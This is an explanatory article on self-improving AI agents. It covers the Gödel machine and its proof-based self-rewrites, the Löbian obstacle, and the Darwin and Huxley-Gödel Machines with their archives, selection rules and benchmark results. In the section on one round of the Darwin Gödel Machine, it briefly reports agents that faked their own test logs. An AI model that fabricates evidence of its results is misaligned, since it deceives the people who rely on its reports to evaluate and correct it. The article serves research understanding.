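# Self-improving AI agents: systems that rewrite themselves, alone and in groups

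## Self-improving agents and the Gödel machine

A self-improving agent is an AI system that changes its own code, instructions, memory or weights and keeps the changes that help. In the 1960s, people made arguments about such machines but could not build them. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber gave the idea an exact mathematical form, the Gödel machine, which nobody has fully built. Most working systems date from 2023 or later, when programmers began to wrap software around language models and let the models edit that software.

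### What an agent can change about itself

In this field, an agent is a program that pursues a task by calling a language model and using tools. The language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text, and its weights are the numbers it learns during training. On its own, the model keeps nothing between calls. Programmers therefore surround it with ordinary software: prompts that tell it what to do, a memory, tools such as a code editor or a web browser, and control logic that chooses the next step. Everything in the agent except the weights is called the scaffold (some people call it a harness). In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) write the agent as a pair, A = (θ, Σ), where θ is the weights and Σ is the scaffold.

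A system can change its model's weights or the scaffold around the model. Changing the weights requires training, which is slow and expensive and affects everything the model does. The scaffold is text and code, so it can be edited quickly, and anyone who dislikes the result can restore the old files. This is largely why systems usually keep the weights fixed and change the scaffold.

Li, Li and Li (2026), in *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N*, argue that an agent with a fixed model can still improve itself by changing its scaffold, provided the change materially affects how the agent uses the model. Their reason is that much of an agent's performance depends on how it searches, checks its work and manages its limited context. By this standard, raising the retry count from three to five would be weak evidence of self-improvement. A new editing tool, or a new procedure for ranking candidate solutions,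 is stronger evidence because it changes how the agent goes about its tasks. That seems right, although the same fixed model has to write every edit.

### Better, still better tomorrow, and better at getting better

People use "self-improvement" for different things. An agent that fails a task, reads the error message and succeeds on the second attempt has improved at that task. If its notes vanish when the session ends, it will fail in the same way next time. Ren and colleagues treat such notes as temporary state and reserve "self-improvement" for lasting changes to the agent's weights or scaffold.

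To keep its gains, a self-improving agent needs somewhere to store them and an evaluator to decide how good each version is. In the early 1980s the evaluator was sometimes a person. Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO rewrote its own problem-solving rules, but its success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted the results and pruned unproductive rules by hand. Current systems mostly use automatic tests and scoring rules. However, an agent that keeps whichever edits raise its score on 100 particular tasks may end up with edits that help only on those tasks. Experimenters guard against this with a held-out test, a set of tasks that they keep out of the improvement process and use only to measure the result.

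Neither of these is yet recursive self-improvement, which also makes the system better at producing later improvements. Suppose two agents each start by solving 20 tasks out of 100. Agent A's edits let it solve two more tasks every round, so it goes to 22, 24 and 26. Agent B's edits add two tasks, then three, then five, so it goes to 22, 25 and 30. Both agents improved and kept their gains, but only B shows any sign that the source of its edits improved too.

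It is only a sign, though, because B may have been lucky in the third round, or A may have become a better improver while the remaining tasks got harder, so that the two effects cancelled out. A cleaner check is to give B's original and latest versions the same program to improve, with the same budget, and compare the gains. If the latest version adds five points and the original adds two, B has become better at improving programs.

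The literature uses these terms more loosely. One of Li and colleagues' criteria for "recursive self-design" is that later rounds can start from the versions a system keeps. Agent A would meet that criterion even if it gained only two points a round forever.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The classic argument for expecting something like agent B comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which considers a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion". The premise about design is hard to deny, but it implies only that each machine can build a better one, and the gains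 could shrink with each generation. If they were 2, 1, 0.5 and so on, halving each time, the total would never pass 4.

Good also gave no procedure for a machine to do any of this, but Schmidhuber did. In Serious Science's recorded lecture *Gödel Machine*, he describes his machine as, in a certain sense, a formal version of Good's informal remarks.

### How the Gödel machine works

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the Gödel machine, a program with two parts that run in parallel. One part is a problem solver, which interacts with the outside world and can be any existing learning algorithm, even a poor one. The other part searches for proofs. The program may rewrite any part of itself, including the proof searcher, but only after the searcher has proved that the rewrite is worth making. The machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a formal system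 can contain statements about its own statements.

"Worth making" needs a definition, and the utility function supplies it. The machine lives once, from time step 1 to time step T, and receives a number r as its reward at each step. In the typical case its utility at time t is the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life:

u(s, Env) = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here s is the complete state of the machine, meaning every bit in its storage, and Env is the state of its environment. E is the expected value, the average over the ways the environment might behave. The sum runs over the machine's own clock, so the utility function accounts for the computing time that proof search takes from the solver. The designer can use a different goal, such as the best worst-case result, as long as it can be written as a formula.

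To prove anything about its future, the machine needs premises. Schmidhuber puts these into the initial program as axioms of six kinds:

- Hardware axioms state how each instruction changes the machine's storage from one step to the next.
- Reward axioms state what counts as reward and what computation and action cost. One of his examples adds 3 to the total whenever a certain pair of input bits reads 11.
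- Environment axioms state whatever the designer knows about how the world responds to outputs. This may be as weak as "the world follows some computable probability distribution".
- A group of standard axioms covers arithmetic, probability and the handling of strings of bits.
- Initial-state axioms give the contents of storage at the start, including the program's own code.
- Utility axioms state the goal.

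A program can contain a full description of itself without harmful circularity, for the same reason that a program can print its own source code.

The proof searcher does not look for proofs directly. It runs many small programs, which Schmidhuber calls proof techniques, and each of them tries to generate a proof. They can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions, which add an axiom, add the result of applying a rule of logic to earlier lines, or record an observed fact about the machine's current storage. An invalid line therefore cannot get in. A proof technique also writes down a candidate program, *switchprog*, that would carry out the rewrite. Then it calls a checking instruction, which looks at whether the last line of the proof has one particular form, that of the target theorem:

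u(state at time t₁, if the machine switches) > u(state at time t₁, if it does not)

This means that running *switchprog* at time t₁ gives higher utility than leaving the code alone and continuing to search. The time t₁ is slightly in the future because checking takes time too. If the line matches and t₁ has not yet passed, the machine hands control to *switchprog*, which may overwrite nearly everything.

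### In what sense the rewrite is optimal

By Schmidhuber's main theorem, this rule is not greedy, so taking the first improvement it finds does not risk missing a much better one. The right-hand side of the inequality is the value of not switching, which means continuing to search, and that value already includes every better rewrite the searcher would find later.

Suppose that running the present code for the rest of the machine's life, with no more rewrites ever, would be worth 100, and that a candidate rewrite is worth 104. A greedy rule would take it. Now suppose that one more hour of search would turn up something that brings the total to 110, with the cost of the hour already deducted. Then the value of not switching is 110. The target theorem for the first candidate is false, so a machine with correct axioms cannot prove it and does not switch. A proof goes through only if switching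 now beats waiting. (Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent. Strictly they need to be true as well, since a consistent set of axioms can still imply falsehoods.)

So a rewrite is "optimal" only in the sense that, under the given axioms and utility function, it is better than waiting for this particular searcher to find something else. It need not be the best possible program. If the axioms about the environment are wrong, the machine can make a disastrous change on the basis of a valid proof.

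Within those limits, the design is fully recursive. The utility function covers the machine's whole remaining life, so a proof that a rewrite is good accounts for its effect on all later rewrites. The machine therefore doesn't need a stack of improvers, each improving the one below, and Schmidhuber says that all these levels collapse into one. The machine would accept a rewrite that adds no immediate reward if it could prove that the change makes larger gains possible later. It can even replace its utility function, but only if the replacement is provably better by the standard of the old one. Because the recursion is a means to reward, the machine may also drop it. Schmidhuber notes that it may delete its proof searcher to save time in an environment where the best policy is to repeat one simple rewarding action forever.

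### Why nobody has built a full version

The proof search is the most obvious difficulty. The initial searcher gives longer proof techniques less time. If there are K possible instructions, a technique of n instructions gets roughly 1/Kⁿ of the total. With ten possible instructions, a technique thirty instructions long gets one part in 10³⁰. If it would finish in one second on its own, the search takes about 10³⁰ seconds to complete it, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. Schmidhuber proves that this search has the best possible *order* of complexity, which holds despite the factor of 10³⁰ because that factor stays the same as the problems get harder. He responds to the size of the factor by pointing out that the machine can rewrite its searcher into a faster one, but the slow searcher has to find that first rewrite. He closes the paper by asking which useful theorems a builder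 should supply as axioms, so that the searcher need not prove them from scratch.

A faster prover would help only if the benefit of a change could be proved. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that for most changes to a real AI system, such a proof is impossible in practice. They give the simple example of adding a tool to a coding agent, say one that runs tests. Whether the tool helps depends on how the language model's training prepared it for such a tool and on the tasks that come up, and a tool that suits one setup can confuse the agent in another. Axioms about the hardware would describe every multiplication inside the model but not how the model tends to behave on future bug reports, and no one has axioms that describe this behavior.

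Schmidhuber acknowledged that a Gödel machine must ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove, either because no proof exists or because the proof is too long for its time and memory. This did not trouble him because, he argued, where there is no proof "humans cannot do much either". That is the weakest point in his defence, since engineers routinely try out unproven changes and keep the ones that work.

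#### What a machine can prove about its successor

Another difficulty would remain even with unlimited computing time. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies agents very similar to Gödel machines. Such an agent departs from its default action only if it has a proof that the alternative is at least as good. If it considers a rewrite that produces a successor of the same design, it must show that the successor will act well. The natural argument is that the successor departs from its default only when it has proved that the departure is at least as good, and whatever it proves is true, so it does at least as well as its default.

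The problem with that argument is its middle step, "whatever the successor proves is true". This means that for any statement φ, if the successor's proof system proves φ, then φ holds. Suppose the successor uses the same proof system as the present agent, and let φ be "0 = 1". The premise then becomes "if this system proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since 0 is not 1, this means the system never proves a contradiction. So to prove the premise, the agent would have to prove within its own system that the system is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, any system of this strength that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. A consistent agent therefore cannot prove the premise, and cannot use this argument to approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does. This is called the Löbian obstacle, after a related theorem by the logician Martin Löb.

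Simply adding the premise as an axiom makes things worse. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose only goal is to press a certain button at some point. It can press now, or wait and face the same choice at the next step. With the extra axiom, it can reason that its next version will either press the button or have a proof that it will be pressed later. Either way the goal is met, so the agent can wait. The same reasoning works at every step, and the agent never presses the button.

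One partial way around the obstacle is a ladder of proof systems, in which each system has an axiom saying that the system below it proves only truths. An agent on the seventh rung can approve a successor on the sixth, and so on down, which permits at most seven rewrites. A better approach permits any number of rewrites. It uses an endless sequence of systems in which each can prove the next one sound, but only for statements of a restricted form, such as "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world" for every t. Fallenstein and Soares tried to extend this result to Gödel machines and found that it does not carry over. A Gödel machine's default is to go on being a Gödel machine, and it cannot prove that the proof checker it would keep using is consistent. An inconsistent checker would accept a proof of anything, including, by luck, a proof in favour of the best possible action. The machine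 therefore cannot rule out that its default is already unbeatable, so it cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better.

It is hard to say how much this would limit a real machine. Some modest edits may have proofs that don't involve the successor's reasoning, such as a proof that a new sorting routine returns the same output in fewer steps. Schmidhuber also offers a relaxed rule that accepts any rewrite that provably does no harm, which may allow more of these edits. An inability to find proofs would probably stop a real machine before this problem did.

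The one serious attempt to build a Gödel machine was still unfinished when Muehlhauser (2013), in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, interviewed the researcher in Schmidhuber's group who was working on it. Steunebrink had built a programming system, Sleight, in which running code can inspect and modify itself, with about 50 million opportunities a second to do so on an ordinary desktop computer. He considered that part solved, but he was still working on how to describe the system's behaviour formally inside the system. He did not yet know how theorem provers would handle proofs about running code that includes the prover, and he listed Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle. He doubted that one could start such a program and just wait. He expected builders to spend a lot of time with their systems, testing them now and then as schools test children, and correcting them.

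### Testing a change instead of proving it

Later systems compromise by trying out a change and keeping it if the results are good. Schmidhuber had done this in the 1990s, before the Gödel machine. His success-story algorithm let a learning program modify itself, checked from time to time whether its rate of reward had risen since each modification, and undid the modifications that no such rise had followed. He thought the Gödel machine was much more powerful in theory, because measuring past success does not lead to provably optimal changes.

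Zhang and colleagues returned to judging changes by measurement, this time using language models to write the changes. Their system edits its own code and then runs the edited version on a set of programming tasks. A search that follows test scores can get stuck, so the system also stores earlier versions to branch from.

A test is much weaker than a proof, partly because its scores are noisy. If an agent solves about half of all tasks, its score will vary by about seven points in either direction between random draws of 50 tasks. A real gain of two points would be indistinguishable from that noise. Reducing the noise to one point takes about 2,500 tasks, and the system would have to run a test of that size after every edit.

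The larger loss is that a benchmark score covers only the tasks in the benchmark, whereas the target theorem covers the rest of the machine's life, including every later rewrite. Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that an agent that scores higher on programming tasks should also be better at modifying itself, because editing its own code is a programming task. If that assumption is wrong, the score can keep rising until there are no tasks left to solve, without the agent getting any better at editing itself.

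## The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues published in May 2025, grew out of about two years of work on programs that use a language model to write agents. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) started with a short "improver", which takes a program and a scoring function, asks a language model for better versions and returns the one with the highest score. They then ran the improver on its own code. With GPT-4, the rewritten improver did better than the original on new instances of a test problem, but with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, the rewriting made it worse. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) used a meta agent to write the code for task agents, which do the assigned task. The task agents beat the hand-designed agents of the time by 13.6 points out of 100 on a reading test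 and by 14.4 on a maths test, but the meta agent never changed. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) replaced the two kinds of agent with a single agent that edits its own code. Over 15 rounds, at a cost of about $7,000, its score rose from 17% to 53% on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports and change requests from open-source Python projects.

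### How one round works

Zhang and colleagues start from one deliberately simple coding agent. It has a prompt, a tool that runs shell commands, and a tool that views, creates or overwrites whole files. The agent calls Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from the AI company Anthropic, and the model's weights stay fixed. The system then runs for 80 rounds and produces one new agent in each.

A round begins when the system picks a parent from the archive, the stored collection of earlier agent versions. The system gives a second language model the log of a task the parent failed, along with the parent's source code, the bug report, the parent's attempted fix, and the benchmark's private tests with their results. Zhang and colleagues chose OpenAI's o1 for this role because it reasoned better than the alternatives. o1 proposes one change meant to make the agent better at programming in general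 and writes it up as a GitHub issue, the kind of ticket programmers use to request a feature. The parent then receives the issue as an ordinary programming task, except that it has to change a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.

Giving o1 the private tests is a questionable choice, since its proposals could carry the answers to particular tasks into the agent's code. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and edits by hand and found no sign of this. However, Sakana AI built the system with Jeff Clune's laboratory, and its announcement, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, describes agents that faked their own test logs.

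Next the system tests the child in stages, because a run of 60 tasks costs about $350. The child first tries ten tasks, which show whether it can still edit code. If it can, it tries 50 more. Only a child that solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks among the two best in the archive goes on to another 140. The leading agents therefore have scores from 200 tasks, and the rest from 60 at most. The 200 tasks have limited variety, because they all come from three Python projects, and about three-quarters come from one of them, the web framework Django.

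Finally, the child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. In the SWE-bench run, 51.3% of the children met this condition. The score doesn't otherwise affect admission, so a child that scores lower than its parent can still join.

### Why the archive keeps weaker agents

An edit that lowers an agent's score can still be a step towards a better agent. Suppose an agent gains the ability to write three candidate fixes for each bug but has no good way to choose among them. It may do slightly worse than before because it uses up its budget on extra fixes. A later edit that adds a way to choose would make the first edit useful. If the system had discarded the weaker agent, it would have to make both edits at once to get the same improvement.

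Hu and colleagues saw something similar when their meta agent designed agents for grid puzzles. The best agent refined its answers with an elaborate feedback procedure that combined ideas from rounds 5, 11 and 12, none of which had scored well when first tried. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run, two of the best agent's ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than the versions they were modified from. Noise in the test may explain some of the drop, which is another reason not to discard an agent after one low score.

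The alternative is to let the best agent so far make every edit, as Robeyns and colleagues did. They found that early ideas strongly influenced later ones. A run that began with a poor idea, such as caching open files, tended to keep producing variations of it.

Most weak agents are just weak, however, and a system that picked parents at random would waste most of its rounds on them. Zhang and colleagues therefore give each agent a weight:

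weight = sigmoid(10(s − 0.5)) / (1 + c)

Here s is the agent's score as a fraction, and c is the number of its children that can still edit code. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at x = 0. An agent's weight therefore rises with its score and falls as it has more such children. The probability that the system picks an agent is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

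Take an archive of three agents:

| Score s | Children c | sigmoid(10(s − 0.5)) | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 4 | 0.731 | 0.146 | 0.19 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.65 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.16 |

The agent with the highest score is no longer the most likely to be chosen, because the system has already branched from it four times. Its probability was 0.54 before it had any children. The agent that scored 0.30 is now almost as likely to be chosen as the one that scored 0.60. No weight reaches zero, so with enough rounds the system can return to any agent that has not yet reached a perfect score.

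The rule is fairly strict at low scores. A childless agent at 0.40 has a weight of 0.27, and one at 0.20 has 0.05, so the better agent must have about five children before their weights are equal. Oddly, c leaves out broken children, so a parent that produces only broken children keeps its full weight, and the system can keep selecting it in later rounds.

### Results with and without the main parts

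On SWE-bench, the score rose from 20.0% for the starting agent to 50.0% for the best one. This was about level with the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced. That agent was designed by hand and scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks with the same version of Claude.

In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues tested the system on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust, most of which require a solution in a single file. OpenAI's small model o3-mini attempted the exercises, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet still edited the agent. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 exercises that guided the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark.

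The second pair of figures is the one to use. The starting agent did equally well on both sets, so the 50 exercises were not unusually easy for it. But a search that picks the highest of many noisy scores tends to pick an agent that was partly lucky, and that agent will tend to score lower on new tasks. The 50.0% on SWE-bench is probably somewhat inflated too, because it comes from tasks that guided the search. The effect should be smaller with 200 tasks, since chance moves a score near 50% by only about 3.5 points.

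To find out which parts of the system mattered, Zhang and colleagues changed one part at a time and ran it again for the same number of rounds:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, always edit the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

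The version with a fixed editor is the most relevant to whether recursion helps. It keeps the archive and the rule for choosing parents, but the starting agent writes every edit, much as the fixed meta agent did for Hu and colleagues. It still gained 19 of the full system's 30 points, so most of the improvement did not require a better editor. The remaining 11 points may come from letting better agents do the editing.

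The version without an archive did worst and made no progress on Polyglot. It is a weak baseline, though, because it continues from the latest agent even when the last edit made that agent worse. The version that always branches from the best agent, as Robeyns and colleagues do, is a better test of what the archive adds. Choosing from a wider range of parents beat that version by about 10 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot.

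These gaps are large, but the comparison has weaknesses. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so that result is repeatable. The results for the other versions, and all results on SWE-bench, appear to come from single runs. The full system also took about two weeks and $22,000 on SWE-bench, while the runs with a fixed editor or no archive cost about $10,000 each. It cost more because more of its children worked and went on to the longer tests, and because its better agents were more expensive to run. With another $12,000, the fixed-editor version could have run many more rounds, but they might not have helped much, since its gains had already tapered off.

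### The tools the agents gave themselves

Six edits separate the starting agent from the best one on SWE-bench:

1. The agent checks each patch before submitting it. If the patch is empty or changes only test files, the agent tries again, up to three attempts in all.
2. The file viewer can show a range of lines instead of the whole file.
3. The editing tool replaces one exact piece of text instead of overwriting the file, and returns an error if that text occurs more than once.
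4. When a conversation grows too long for the model, the agent summarises the older messages and continues.
5. The agent writes up to three candidate patches, runs the project's existing tests on each, and calls a model to compare them and pick one.
6. Each new attempt starts with the earlier patches and their test results in the prompt, and the agent calls the model to choose only when the best scores are tied.

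Programmers would recognise all of these. The starting code already contained the function that picks between tied patches, though the agent's main procedure did not use it. On Polyglot, the winning agent ended up with a similar set of features, including text replacement, an undo command and repeated attempts informed by test results.

Some of the gain came from fixing a weakness in the starting agent, which had to rewrite a whole file to change one line. This made it slow and caused needless mistakes. Robeyns and colleagues also started with an agent that could only overwrite files, and it soon built itself more precise editing tools. They attribute much of their early improvement to faster editing and lower cost under a five-minute time limit, and caution that speed matters less for ordinary SWE-bench scores.

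A test with another model supports this. When Zhang and colleagues put the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the starting agent, it solved 19.0% of the 200 tasks, no better than the older model. In the best agent from the SWE-bench run, it solved 59.5%, so the stronger model helped only when the agent had better tools. Switching from the starting agent to the best one also raised o3-mini's score from 23.0% to 33.0%, which shows that the edits helped models not used in the search.

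They also helped on other tasks. The agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, close to the 30.7% scored by the agent developed on Polyglot itself. No Polyglot exercise had influenced the first agent, so this was a held-out test, and perhaps the best evidence that the system found generally useful tools. An agent developed only on Python exercises did about as well in the other languages as one developed on all the languages.

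Transfer from Polyglot was weaker. The best Polyglot agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, against 20.0% for the starting agent. When Zhang and colleagues replaced o3-mini on the Polyglot exercises, the gain over the starting agent shrank to 1.3 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.2 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They count these figures as further evidence of transfer, but gains that small could easily be noise. The Polyglot edits may mostly have made up for o3-mini's weaknesses.

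### What the scores mean now

All of these results date from the spring of 2025, and both the benchmark and the agents have changed since. OpenAI, which had released SWE-bench Verified in 2024, stopped using it in February 2026. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2026) cites flawed tests and the leakage of tasks into training data. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor, but in July 2026 it reported that leading models' scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. By then its engineers had found that about 30% of those tasks were broken, and it withdrew the recommendation (Ganhotra, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, 2026).

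Zhang and colleagues thought it likely that SWE-bench tasks were in the model's training data, and they saw less risk of this with Polyglot. Such leakage makes the 50% hard to interpret as a measure of skill. It affects the comparison with 20% less, because both agents used the same model, but it could still have inflated the gain. If the model had memorised a fix, a better editing tool might have been all it needed to enter that fix correctly.

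Current agents do work far beyond these tests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that a tester used the model to migrate 680,000 lines of code in less than a day. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) reports that the same model beat the expert solution on 86 of 100 scientific programming tasks, in which agents had up to 12 hours to improve a working program. Private company code is still hard for agents. The top agent in Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) had a resolution rate of 38.8%, although that benchmark has only ten tasks.

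Much of this progress came from new models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 70.6% on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, where its predecessor scored 10.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026). It is unclear how much the six edits would add to a model like that. Robeyns and colleagues found little improvement on maths and science questions that their reasoning model could already answer well alone, and they suspected some of the added steps interrupted its reasoning. A scaffold may help more on longer programming jobs.

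### What could improve and what stayed fixed

Zhang and colleagues attribute the full system's lead over the fixed editor to a feedback loop, in which agents that program better make better edits to themselves and so improve further. This is easy to believe for some of the six edits. A tool that replaces one passage in a long file, for example, is as useful on the agent's own code as on Django's. The explanation also fits the share of children that could still edit code, which was 51.3% in the full system and 32.5% with the fixed editor.

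Zhang and colleagues only assume this link between programming skill and self-modification. Sakana AI presents it as a finding, but the results don't quite show it. A higher score shows only that an agent fixes more bugs in projects like Django, and a child that still works may be no better than its parent. The comparison with the fixed editor is more direct evidence, but it compares whole runs, so it doesn't show whether a given agent made better edits than its ancestors did. Researchers have since examined the system's logs to check this.

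The agents also could not change the language model's weights, the tests, the rules for choosing parents and admitting children to the archive, o1, or the prompt that told o1 how to look for improvements. The restriction on o1 and its prompt matters because o1 decided what each edit should do and the agent only carried it out, so an agent could get better at implementing proposals but not at thinking of them. Zhang and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to letting the agent diagnose its own failures, and they leave giving agents control over the archive and the choice of parents to future work.

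## Whether better agents make better modifications

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours high-scoring agents as parents because Zhang and colleagues assumed that an agent that programs well will also edit itself well. A run's final score can't confirm this, because it depends on both the quality of the edits and which ones the system keeps. Two later studies looked within runs, one by following the agents' descendants and the other by examining individual edits.

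### High scores and good descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* whether an agent's score predicts how good its descendants will be. They ran the Darwin Gödel Machine, Robeyns and colleagues' self-improving coding agent, and their own new method, and compared each agent's score with the highest score among its descendants. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and 0 would mean none. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the correlation was 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 0.44 for Robeyns and colleagues' agent. On Polyglot, the correlations were 0.38 and 0.27, respectively.

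Wang and colleagues call an agent's capacity to lead to better agents its metaproductivity, and they call the weak link between this capacity and the agent's scores the metaproductivity–performance mismatch. In one of their runs, an agent changed its own code so that a single instruction to modify itself set off several modifications in a row. The mismatch could arise from changes like this one, which might affect every later edit without raising the agent's score on bug reports.

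However, the correlations probably exaggerate the mismatch. Both scores come from short, noisy tests, and noise lowers a correlation even when the underlying qualities match. An agent with many descendants also has more chances for one of them to get a lucky score.

*From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) provides similar evidence from agents that search for better training algorithms for language models, keeping three parents in each round. In 11 of 21 rounds, the highest-scoring parent was not the one with the best eventual descendant. Chance would give 14 on average, so the scores predicted the best parent only slightly better than chance.

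Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Beneath the Surface*. They took four groups of four finished agents, used the same procedure to make three modified versions of each agent, and measured the average gain. The highest-scoring agent did not have the largest gain in any group, but that would happen by chance about a third of the time, and a high scorer has fewer failed tasks left to solve. The selection rules of existing methods picked the most improvable agent more than 55% of the time on coding tasks, but less than 18% of the time on banking tasks, where a random pick would succeed 25% of the time.

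An agent can produce the best descendant without making the largest improvement. Suppose an agent that scores 50% produces a descendant that scores 52%, while one that scores 30% produces a descendant that scores 45%. The second agent made the larger improvement, 15 points against 2, but the first has the better descendant. Someone who wants the best final agent may be right to start from the higher scorer, even if it is no better at making modifications.

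### Clade metaproductivity

In biology, a clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants. Wang and colleagues took the idea from the biologist Julian Huxley and defined the clade metaproductivity (CMP) of an agent *a* as follows:

CMP(a) = E[ U(best agent in the clade of a when the search ends) ]

Here U is the share of tasks an agent solves, and the "best" agent is the one the search would select at the end. E is the average over the ways the rest of the search might go. CMP therefore depends on descendants that don't exist yet, so an agent with a mediocre score can have a high CMP.

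Nobody can calculate this during a search, so Wang and colleagues estimate it from the results so far. They add up all the tasks that the agent and its descendants have passed, and divide by all the tasks they have attempted. For example:

| | Own results | Children's results | Own score | Estimated CMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 12 of 20 | 5 of 10, 4 of 10 | 0.60 | 21/40 = 0.53 |
| Agent B | 9 of 20 | 14 of 20, 13 of 20 | 0.45 | 36/60 = 0.60 |

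A search that follows scores would modify A next, while one that follows estimated CMP would probably modify B. The estimate is also less noisy than a single agent's score because it draws on more results. However, an agent with no children has only its own results, so the estimate can't identify a promising agent until the search has branched from it.

In Wang and colleagues' own search, the estimate correlated with the best descendant's score at 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. To keep the test from being circular, they left out the agent's own results and the whole branch that contained its best descendant. The comparison with plain scores is still somewhat uneven, because the estimate uses results from other descendants, which a score cannot include, and each correlation comes from a different search.

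Relying on descendants can also mislead a search. *Organon* (2026) describes a system for scientific discovery whose agent can change its own search rules. In one task, the agent rated each program by the higher of two scores, its own and its best child's. This kept a program with a 1.13-fold improvement ahead of one with a 2.85-fold improvement, and led to the two worst results in the batch. The agent then cut the weight of the children's results to 5%.

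### Creating agents and testing them separately

The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new agent on a batch of tasks right after creating it. It keeps testing an agent that has failed nine tasks in a row instead of switching to an older, more promising one. The Huxley-Gödel Machine separates creation from testing, so at each step it either creates one new agent or runs one existing agent on one task.

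The system creates a new agent whenever N^0.6 is at least the current number of agents, where N is the number of tests so far. This allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and 55 after 800. The average agent therefore gets about 15 tests by the end, but the system distributes them very unevenly.

The system chooses which agent to modify by Thompson sampling. It draws a random number for each agent from a distribution centred near the agent's estimated CMP, and picks the agent with the highest number. The distribution is wide when there are few results and narrow when there are many, so an agent from a little-tested clade is sometimes picked. The distributions also narrow as the budget runs out, which makes the choice less random.

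The system chooses which agent to test in the same way, but uses only the agent's own results. Strong agents therefore get more tests and count for more in their clade's average. This brings the estimate closer to CMP, which is based on the best descendant rather than the average one. At the end, the system returns the agent with the highest pessimistic estimate of its score. An agent that solved 40 of 60 tasks would beat one that solved three of three.

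Separate steps also let each processor start new work as soon as it finishes its previous step. But easy tasks finish sooner, so new agents initially look better than they are. Wang and colleagues saw many agents succeed on their first ten tasks and then do worse, though the bias had almost disappeared after 50 tasks.

### The link to the Gödel machine

Wang and colleagues prove that a program with access to the true CMP of every agent could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. The theorem needs several assumptions:

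- Only the score of the final agent matters, and there is no reward along the way.
- Tests are repeatable, so an agent's expected result on a task doesn't depend on when it runs or what happened before.
- The machine knows its utility function completely, and finding proofs costs nothing.
- The budget is finite and known, and each self-modification costs exactly one unit.

In this setting, the machine has a parent and a child and must choose which to modify next. Every agent it can reach from then on belongs to the clade of the one it picks. The expected score of the final agent is therefore the CMP of that pick, so choosing the agent with the higher CMP maximizes expected utility. If the two CMPs are equal, the machine keeps the parent.

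The theorem assumes that proof search uses no resources and that the machine needs no axioms about an uncertain world, which removes most of what makes a Gödel machine hard to build. It also applies only to the true CMP, so it guarantees nothing about a search that uses the estimate. The theorem gives a reason to estimate CMP, but the evidence for the Huxley-Gödel Machine itself is experimental.

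### How much the new search gained

Wang and colleagues gave each method the same starting agent and a budget of 800 tests. On SWE-bench, OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the edits and the smaller GPT-5 mini attempted the tasks. On Polyglot, two of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder models did the same jobs.

| Method | SWE-bench (60 tasks) | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
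| Robeyns and colleagues' agent | 50.0% | Failed before the end | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The saving in computing time is large, but some of it comes from keeping the processors busy rather than from choosing better parents. The lead in accuracy is about two tasks on each benchmark. Chance can move a score on 60 tasks by six points, and the table appears to show one run of each method.

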